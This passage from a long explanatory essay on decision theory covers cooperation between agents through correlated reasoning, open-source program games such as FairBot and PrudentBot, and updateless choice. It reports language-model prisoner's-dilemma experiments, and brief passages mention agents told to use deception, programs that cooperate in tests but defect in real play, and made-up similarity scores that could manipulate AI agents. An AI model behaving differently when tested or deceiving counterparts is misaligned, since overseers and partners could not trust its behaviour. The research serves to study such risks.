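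The thresholds fall as cooperation becomes more productive. If each unit of material made k items for the other agent, b would have to be above 1/k and p above (k + 1)/(2k). At k = 10, the thresholds are 10% and 55%.

A can't find either number from a record of past agreement. Two agents that defect against everyone agree every time, yet neither has reason to think the other would cooperate if it cooperated itself. To find p or b, A has to know what B would do if A made a choice it may never have made before.

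### Near-copies and FDT

The earlier calculation used p for an imperfect copy that made the same choice 90% of the time. Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, argues that this calculation isn't justified under FDT. Nobody can compute what an ideal updateless or functional theory recommends in every case, so real agents will approximate it. One might sample possible futures at random, while another uses rules of thumb for planning. These approximations are different functions, and each has its own node in the graph. An arrow runs from the ideal theory's recommendation to each of these nodes.

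When A performs FDT's surgery on its own node, it cuts the arrow from the ideal, and nothing changes at B's node. This leaves A in the same position as a CDT agent, so it defects. A would cooperate if the chance that B uses exactly the same approximation were above one in three, but there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance is tiny. Levinstein and Soares had said that FDT would cooperate with a close approximation of a twin, but Kollin found no explanation of why being close would be enough.

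Kollin's remedy is to use conditional probability instead of surgery. A then considers how likely B is to cooperate, given that A's procedure returned "cooperate". That output would be evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what B's approximation will return. Suppose A initially thinks that the ideal is equally likely to recommend either choice, and that each agent independently follows the ideal 90% of the time. The chance that B cooperates is then 82% if A does and 18% if A doesn't. This difference of 64 percentage points is almost twice what A needs. On the same assumptions, A's requirement would be met if each agent followed the ideal only about 79% of the time.

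There are several ways to defend the surgical version. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy problem, so perhaps both agents compute the ideal answer exactly and approximate only in harder cases. Or A could perform the surgery on the ideal's recommendation, since it knows that both approximations derive from it, and count B as following with some probability. Kollin thinks this might work but sees no principled way to formalise it. One reader objected that Kollin's argument takes the rules for drawing logical nodes too seriously. The reader sees the nodes as practical tools for predicting what happens when one decides, which needn't match the exact details of anyone's software. That seems right, but it means A has to judge which shared features of two agents to represent as a node, and FDT has no method for this.

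The conditional version can fail too. If A and B developed from different first principles that their designers chose, rather than from a common ideal, their choices may be too weakly correlated for either version to recommend cooperation.

### What an agent already knows

The 64-point difference depends on A not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose A has studied the question and is 99% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. B is then about 90% likely to cooperate if A cooperates, and about 83% likely if A defects. The difference is now only 7 points, so A should defect, even though A is almost certain that an ideal reasoner would cooperate. Once A knows the theory's recommendation, which is the common cause of both choices, A learns hardly anything more about B's choice from its own. The common cause is said to "screen off" one choice from the other.

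Defenders of EDT have long answered the smoking lesion case with the "Tickle Defense", which relies on screening off. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. This defense allows an EDT agent to smoke, but it can also remove the agent's reason to cooperate.

DiGiovanni disputes the idea that everyday life is full of Newcomb-like problems. Soares had suggested that people constantly leak information about how they decide. For example, a person's trustworthiness affects both what they do and the slight facial expressions that others react to. DiGiovanni replies that someone who is thinking of behaving badly should take into account what they already know about their own trustworthiness and how they are reasoning. After that, the bad act may tell them nothing new about how others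 see them, since seriously considering it may already have produced the suspicious expression. Similarly, a job candidate who resolves to be bold does better in the interview because the resolution causes them to act more confidently.

DiGiovanni aims this objection at everyday cases and is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The objection is much weaker when the other agent is an exact copy. Whatever A knows about its own leanings, it doesn't know the result of its deliberation until it has finished, and the copy's result will be the same. A and B fall somewhere between exact copies and the people in a job interview. The correlation that matters to A is the one that remains after it accounts for everything it knows about them both, and this has to be above 1/3.

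Kollin's updateless agent can avoid part of the problem by calculating the probabilities from a standpoint it had before it worked out what the ideal recommends. An ordinary EDT agent can't do this.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

A correlation too weak to justify cooperation on its own may still be enough when A has other reasons to cooperate. Paul Christiano imagines two civilisations that see each other once through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a game in which cooperating means running a 1% risk of dying and defecting means exposing the other player to a 2% risk of death. Christiano gives three reasons why someone might cooperate.

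Kindness, K, is how much a player values the other's survival compared with their own. Correlation, C, is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if this one does, because they think alike. Reciprocity, R, is the further increase that comes from the other player predicting this one's choice. If the other player cooperates only with people they expect to cooperate, this effect exists even when the two think nothing alike. Christiano recommends cooperating when the three add up to more than 0.5.

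In the paperclip game, the total has to be above roughly 1/3, where K is the value of a thumbtack in paperclips. (The sum isn't exact, because an agent that cared about thumbtacks would also mind the ones B gives up by cooperating.) For A, K is zero, so C and R alone have to add up to more than roughly 1/3.

Christiano is cautious about both. He thinks C probably isn't zero but could be extremely small, and that watching other people play would screen off much of it. He expects it to be larger for updateless agents. Reciprocity alone would require people to predict one another far better than they can today, though agents that can read each other's source code may be able to prove what each will do. He also argues that tiny correlations with a vast number of distant players could add up, if the universe is large enough to contain them.

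One reader doubted that correlation and reciprocity are separate. People may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind, so a kind disposition already contains a rough prediction about strangers. The distinction is blurred but still useful, because either can be missing. B may reason as A does without knowing anything about A, or it may predict A perfectly and defect anyway.

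### Equilibria for players who think alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a general theory out of the idea that similar players follow one another's changes of mind. In their "similarity equilibrium", no player can gain by switching strategy when each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays put. If two players both use strategy s, this means that for every alternative s′,

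u(s, s) ≥ b · u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) · u(s′, s),

where u gives a player's payoff from its own strategy, written first, and the other's. At b = 0 a player switches alone, and this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 it picks out whichever strategy is best when everyone uses it, which is how exact copies ought to choose on EDT's account. In the paperclip game, mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium when b is below 1/3, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above it.

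Kundu and colleagues also prove that in an n-player equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff from the best common strategy minus R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹), where R is the gap between that player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If one player switches to the best common strategy, all the others follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise, the player gets at most R less than if everyone had followed. Since no player can gain by switching in equilibrium, the player's equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the bound.

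For A, R is 40, so at b = 0.9 the theorem guarantees at least 26 paperclips, and A actually gets 30. The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With ten players and b still at 0.9, the permitted shortfall is 61% of R.

The theory covers only symmetric games, where the players' positions are interchangeable, and even these may not have an equilibrium. In one example, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes business from the other. No strategy is stable when the parameter b is between 0.4 and 0.5. Kundu and colleagues intend the theory mainly to describe how language models behave, and they note that a causal decision theorist would reject it as an account of how to choose.

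In a model that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2023, each player submits a policy that chooses an action after receiving a measure of how different the two submitted policies are. Agents in Meulemans and colleagues' model receive no such measure. They predict their own actions along with everything else in the world, and treat what they are about to do as evidence about agents that seem similar to them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents end up close to a state where each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the possibilities each agent considers.

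### Language models that are told they are similar

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma where both players get 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. They told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it how similar the other agent's reasoning about such problems was to its own, as a percentage, and that the other agent knew this. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and in this first experiment it wasn't based on any measurement. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each level, so cooperation rates in the middle of the range are rough estimates.

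When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The models' behavior varied widely once the prompt included a similarity score.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several levels |
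| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then down to none |
| GPT-4o | Random at every score, rising slowly |

The six models that went from no cooperation to full cooperation all reached the latter at scores between 60% and 80%. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when b is above 1/2 or p is above 3/4, depending on how the score is interpreted, and the models' written reasoning includes both calculations. Gemini and Qwen calculated a threshold of 50% by assuming that the other player either copied them or chose independently. In one answer at a score of 80%, Claude calculated values of 1.6 for cooperation and 1.4 for defection, which assumes that the other player does the opposite whenever it doesn't match. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen's assumption was much more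 common.

The reasoning also suggests that the models cooperated mostly because they expected to earn more points that way, rather than out of kindness. A separate language model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent at every score, and concern for the players' combined welfare hardly appeared. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

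Two agents can reason exactly alike, know it, and still both defect. Some models argued for defecting even at a similarity score of 100%. In one answer, Claude reasoned that the two players thought identically, that defecting was better for each whatever the other did, and that both would therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. These models settled on defection through the dominance argument, then used the similarity to predict that both players would give that answer. Hofstadter's players instead use the similarity to compare the two answers they might share.

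Some changes to the game had the effect the theory predicts. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10 points, keeping the cost of cooperating at 1, the threshold for b fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its switch to cooperation became sharper and moved close to the predicted 50%. Cooperation was much harder to get with three players. Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and DeepSeek's cooperation rate never rose above 42%.

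Other changes affected the players' choices when they shouldn't have. When the prompt stated how different the players were instead of how similar (20% different rather than 80% similar, for example), Gemma cooperated only if the stated difference was zero, and Claude defected at every level.

### Scores that mean nothing

The score should matter only if it is evidence of what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, a set of Newcomb-like problems, and the prisoner's dilemma experiment itself. Other scores were supposedly based on sequences of die rolls and coin tosses that an outside process had generated and assigned to each model, which give no evidence of how anyone reasons.

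The source made very little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the dice and coins as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to any others. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. For these models the word "similar" seems to do a good deal of the work. (Claude's drop to zero at high scores disappeared once the prompt named a source, so that result may not be robust.)

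The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs drawn from five models and had the models play each other. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers, it depended heavily on the test. Scores from the moral and personality tests led to average payoffs of about 1.7 points, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models gave such different answers that they nearly always defected, and the average payoff was 1.02.

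When the models instead judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, the average rose to 1.62. The models had not changed, but they judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers were. Emanuel Tewolde, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that such cooperation can be "poorly grounded". Kundu and colleagues also warn that people could use made-up scores to manipulate AI agents.

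Two related studies suggest that models respond to expected agreement more than to a sense of kinship. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When a model expected a partner's choices to match its own, it cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that model agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues explain that those agents had no similarity score and inferred their similarity from records of earlier play, either against each other or against the same third parties. Such records are better evidence about a partner than a percentage alone, though a record of agreement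 can still mislead if neither player has ever varied its choice.

Capable models don't seem to be converging on one way of playing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models on 38 games and finds that how they cooperate varies by developer and generation. Their views on decision theory may be converging, however. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT, a trend Oesterheld and colleagues first reported. Such attitudes would make a model more willing to treat its own choice as evidence about a similar partner's choice, but they wouldn't make the partner more similar. A more capable model might also notice sooner when a score comes from coin tosses.

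Kundu and colleagues' players each aimed to get points for themselves, so their interests conflicted as A's and B's do. The results show that a conflict of interest doesn't stop a model from reasoning about a shared choice. But the prompt described the game in the same terms for both players, so the models never had to work out that "make thumbtacks" for one player is the same choice as "make paperclips" for the other.

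## Cooperation by reading each other's source code

Agents A and B could cooperate without reasoning alike if each could read the other's program before choosing. A could check B's code and make thumbtacks only if it showed that B would make paperclips in return. Game theorists model this as an open-source game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses a move.

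### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that achieves cooperation this way cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, A gets 30 paperclips and B gets 30 thumbtacks. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 10, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a "program equilibrium" in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

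Even a player who follows CDT could choose to submit CliqueBot, because the player's choice of program affects what the other program does. The program itself is in a position much like that of someone facing Newcomb's two boxes. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the program decides after the other program has read its code, which is the event that lets it benefit.

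CliqueBot is brittle. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each came up with the program in the 1980s, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic. So Howard's program would defect against McAfee's. A and B would have to agree on an exact text beforehand, and A couldn't write a preference for paperclips into its program unless B's program contained the same words.

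### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would look at what the other program does, not at how it is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and cooperates if and only if such a proof exists. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express facts about what a program returns and what is provable. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

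Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so both searches seem bound to fail, which would make both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. Surprisingly, this means that a trustworthy system can't prove that sentence about every S. If Peano arithmetic could prove it about "2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

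The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, and so is the fact that L is provable, so S is provable. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. We have shown that if L is provable, then S, and this statement is equivalent to L. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this argument, so it proves L. It can also prove that L is provable, and from these two results it proves S.

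Now suppose A and B each write their own version of FairBot. Let *a* be the statement that A's program makes thumbtacks after reading B's, and *b* the statement that B's program makes paperclips after reading A's. Barasz and colleagues show that both programs cooperate, in a proof that doesn't depend on the two having the same code:

1. B's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *a*, so if *a* is provable, *b* is true. Likewise, if *b* is provable, *a* is true.
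2. If *a* and *b* are both provable, then both are true.
3. A proof of "*a* and *b*" provides a proof of each. So if "*a* and *b*" is provable, it is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can establish all this from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "*a* and *b*".
5. Each program finds the proof it is searching for. A makes thumbtacks and B makes paperclips.

The two versions can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axiom systems. The proof also doesn't refer to what either agent wants. A needs to know that B's program will make paperclips, but not why B submitted it.

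Mutual defection would be just as consistent with FairBot's definition, but two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study the mirror image of FairBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program defects against it and otherwise cooperates. By the same logic, two of these programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. When FairBot meets its mirror image, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. The two must make opposite moves because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of the same length, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

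### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, like the rock in Soares's example. FairBot gives up paperclips by doing this and gets nothing in return. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second condition excludes programs that cooperate regardless of their opponent.

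PrudentBot carries out the second check in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it would not cooperate even with itself.

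The table gives the number of paperclips A gets for each pair of programs.

| A's program | B: CooperateBot | B: DefectBot | B: FairBot | B: PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FairBot | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| PrudentBot | 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every program here. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, which may seem mean, by arguing that people do this sort of thing without thinking about it. For example, someone with a cold could regard the virus as a player that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody repays it by infecting their friends.

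No program does best against every possible opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects only against it. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. They don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, though they have no formal argument for ignoring it.

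### An agent that searches for proofs about its own choice

FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules that happen to suit the prisoner's dilemma, rather than pursuing goals. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based UDT, an agent that works out its choice from a utility function. It offers one way to reason about a function having a different output, by searching for proofs instead of performing surgery on a graph.

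The agent has a description of its own program and of its surroundings, including any other programs in them. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking for each action whether Peano arithmetic proves "if my program returns this action, this outcome results". It takes the first action for which there is a proof, or a default action if no such proof exists.

A's list is 40, 30, 10 and 0 paperclips, and B's list has the same numbers of thumbtacks. The agents' procedures differ only in these lists, which their goals determine. For A to cooperate, Peano arithmetic must prove "if A makes thumbtacks, B makes paperclips", which implies that A gets 30 paperclips by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein work through the case of two identical agents, where the proof is immediate. A and B aren't identical, but Löb's theorem makes the proof possible for them too.

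Let M be the statement that A and B either both cooperate or both defect. Suppose M is provable. Then a sentence such as "if A cooperates, A gets 30 paperclips" is provable exactly when "if B cooperates, B gets 30 thumbtacks" is, because swapping the agents turns one into the other. If A and B also check their options in the same order, both searches stop at the same point and the agents make the same choice. So if M is provable, M is true. By Löb's theorem, M is therefore provable. A can then prove that cooperating yields 30 paperclips and defecting yields 10, so it cooperates. B likewise cooperates to get more thumbtacks.

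The remaining worry is that A might find a misleading proof first. In logic, "if A defects, A gets 40 paperclips" is true whenever A doesn't defect. If Peano arithmetic proved that A doesn't defect, it would also prove this sentence, and A might defect because of it. If A did, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. As long as it proves only truths, it can't prove in advance that A will reject either option, so the proofs A finds are genuine.

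This safeguard works only when the agent is reasoning about its own program. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "low", although "high" would yield 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. If someone uses the procedure to find this program's best option, the procedure picks "medium" if it checks "medium" before "high". This is because the program provably never returns "medium", which makes the statement "if it returns 'medium', the result is 3" provable.

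The order in which the agents check actions can also matter in the paperclip game. If A checks "cooperate" first and B checks "defect" first, the argument for M fails. Everything is provable in an inconsistent system, so there A would stop at "cooperate" and B at "defect". Peano arithmetic can't rule this case out because it can't prove its own consistency. As a result, neither agent finds a proof about any of its outcomes and each takes its default action, so whether they cooperate depends on the defaults written into their programs.

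The agent also needs certainty. If B cooperated only 90% of the time, A could prove nothing about how many paperclips it would get. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that an agent could use logical induction to have degrees of confidence in an unfamiliar program. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

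### How long the proofs take

The programs described so far can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch gives FairBot a limit k, so it checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Two of these programs defect against each other when k is too small for any relevant proof. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers different programs with different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

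Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. Levine lists this as an open problem, along with whether the limit grows at a manageable rate as the programs get longer. Duclaux and colleagues have checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, that two limited FairBots cooperate, but they too show only that some sufficient limit exists.

To confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot, a limited PrudentBot also has to prove that FairBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search failed can't always fit within that search's own limit, and how much longer it must be is an open question. A proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't have this problem because it relies on both searches succeeding. So PrudentBot, which avoids giving paperclips away for nothing, may need considerably more computing power than FairBot.

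### Many equilibria

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching, so the pair is still a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the paperclip game, that minimum is 10. For example, B might turn all its material into paperclips while A turns only half of its own into thumbtacks, which gives A 35 paperclips and B 15 thumbtacks. Programs that defect after any departure from this arrangement would keep it in place.

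Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot give no guidance on which of several cooperative outcomes to choose, so two agents could still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria a population of programs might reach. They paired eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, at random and let those with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. This helps explain how cooperation could become established among programs that compete over many generations. It is less relevant to A and B, who submit one program each and never meet again.

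### Programs that can't fully read each other

Barasz and colleagues assume that players exchange source code perfectly reliably, which real agents seldom can. They don't claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that even when an agent has the right code, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

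Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, reading brings no benefit. When players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which for A and B means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs isn't enough if someone can write one that cooperates in the tests and defects in the real game. In their experiments, cooperation generally rose as programs had more information about each other.

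### Running the other program

Instead of looking for a proof, a program could run the other program and see what it does. But if both do this, each runs the other running itself, and they never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations.

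DefectBot can exploit such a program 5% of the time. But if A submits one, B still does best by cooperating. Cooperating raises the chance that A cooperates from 5% to 100%, and with these payoffs an increase of about 33 percentage points would be enough to make it worthwhile. This works even if B's program is hard to interpret, as long as A can run it.

With three players the method fails, because each program has to simulate two others, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many rounds of simulation to run, and passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so every chain of simulations ends. They prove that such programs can achieve essentially all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's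 theorem. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve them all.

### Language models as players and readers

In practice, people have struggled to write programs that analyse other programs. In an open 2013 tournament, entrants' programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models might do better because they can read unfamiliar code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of one another's programs, instead of relying on formal proof.

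In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can do this reading. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. This task was fairly easy because the opponent was fixed and never read the strategy's code, whereas A and B would each have to predict a program that was also predicting them.

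The researchers then had a model, Kimi K2, write programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only honest agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

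The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterward, when they could respond to the opponent's earlier behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, most settled on simple rules of reciprocity. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about one-shot games, where programs have no history to respond to and can only read the code.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player writes its strategy in ordinary prose instead of code. A language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player splits a sum of 60 equally or takes it all. Every strategy plays both roles against every other. Of the nine strategies, "Mirror" scored highest. It shares with another strategy if and only if that strategy would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. The ranking depends on which strategies compete,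 though, and seven of these nine shared with some opponents and took from others.

When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are equally consistent with their instructions, as cooperating and defecting were for two FairBots. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but nothing in Mirror's text determines which outcome occurs. The language model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model's own disposition rather than to the strategy. Two other models, one from a different company, agreed with the first on more than 96% of all decisions, so current models may share this disposition. But two agents that relied on it would be trusting the interpreter of their strategies, and a different interpreter could have both agents take everything based on the same two texts.

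## Updateless choice and trade between possible worlds

When two FairBots cooperate, both exist and each benefits from the other's move. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can also recommend helping an agent that never existed, because that agent would have helped in return. This recommendation comes from how UDT treats evidence.

### Choosing a policy by the prior

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes an agent as a program that takes in everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an action. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points, and as in FDT, the agent's choice determines the output at every point. Because the agent doesn't know which program describes its world, it considers many candidates. A subroutine that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" estimates how each candidate would run given each possible choice.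 Dai leaves open how the subroutine would do this.

UDT in its current form ranks whole policies. A policy f assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the agent picks the f with the highest value of

Σ P(w) · U(w, f),

summed over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, f) is the agent's utility in w if its program follows f there. The agent then does whatever f says for the observation it has actually made. (Dai also allowed for agents whose preferences about one world depend on what happens in another, which this sum leaves out.)

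The probabilities P(w) never change, because the agent doesn't condition on what it has observed, which is how MacDermott and colleagues define updatelessness. The agent can still respond to evidence, because f may prescribe different actions for different observations. If what the agent does after observing x matters only in worlds where it observes x, the best action for x is the one that maximises the sum over just those worlds. Updating on x would divide all their probabilities by the same number, P(x), so it would rank the actions in the same order.

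Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. The policy with the best average score across all possible draw orders starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated on each draw would give the same answers.

UDT departs from updating when an agent's action after one observation also affects worlds where the agent observes something else. This usually happens because someone in those worlds predicts the action.

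### Why version 1.1 selects whole policies

In Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, an agent waits for an observation and then looks for the best action to take after it, without comparing policies. In 2010 Dai found that this could go wrong and proposed UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its policy first. McAllister formally defines both versions in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*.

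UDT 1.0 has trouble when an agent must coordinate with the self it would have been if it had observed something else. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and asks it to say "left" or "right". The agent wins $10 if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. For a UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads, the better answer depends on what it would say on tails, which depends in turn on what it would say on heads. If it expects both selves to give the same answer because they run the same program, it expects to win nothing with either answer.

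A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. Two give the same answer on heads and tails and win nothing, while the two that give different answers win $10. The agent breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and chooses "left on heads, right on tails". This calculation doesn't use the result of the toss, so both selves arrive at the same policy and each carries out its own part.

UDT 1.0 can also settle on a poor answer when a better one is obvious. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and asks for $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. It might ask for $10 on heads because it expects to ask for $10 on tails, and vice versa. UDT 1.1 compares the policies directly, so it always asks for $20.

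The improvement requires more computation. With two possible actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million policies to compare. But as McAllister points out, the agent needs to find the best one only once, and can then look up its action for each observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test of updateless choice is a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov published in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The blogger Scott Alexander retold it with more extreme stakes, as quoted in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018). In his version, a predictor who never errs or lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $5. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $5 on heads. The agent first learns of this when the predictor reports that the coin landed heads and asks for the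 money.

By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent hands over the $5. The predictor needn't be perfect. If it is right with probability q, paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.5000025.

Once an agent that updates hears the result, it gives tails a probability of zero and expects only to lose $5 by paying. It therefore refuses under both CDT and EDT. Under EDT, paying would be evidence that the predictor would have handed over the million on tails, but that evidence no longer affects how much money the agent expects to get.

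Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it gains nothing by building a reputation. It also can't assume that the coin landed tails in another branch of a quantum universe and made another version of it rich, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch.

### Whether to pay once the coin has landed

Nesov admits that paying seems absurd from the agent's point of view. One reader objected that the game is over, and money spent in this world can't buy anything in a world that didn't happen. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same complaint about the transparent boxes.

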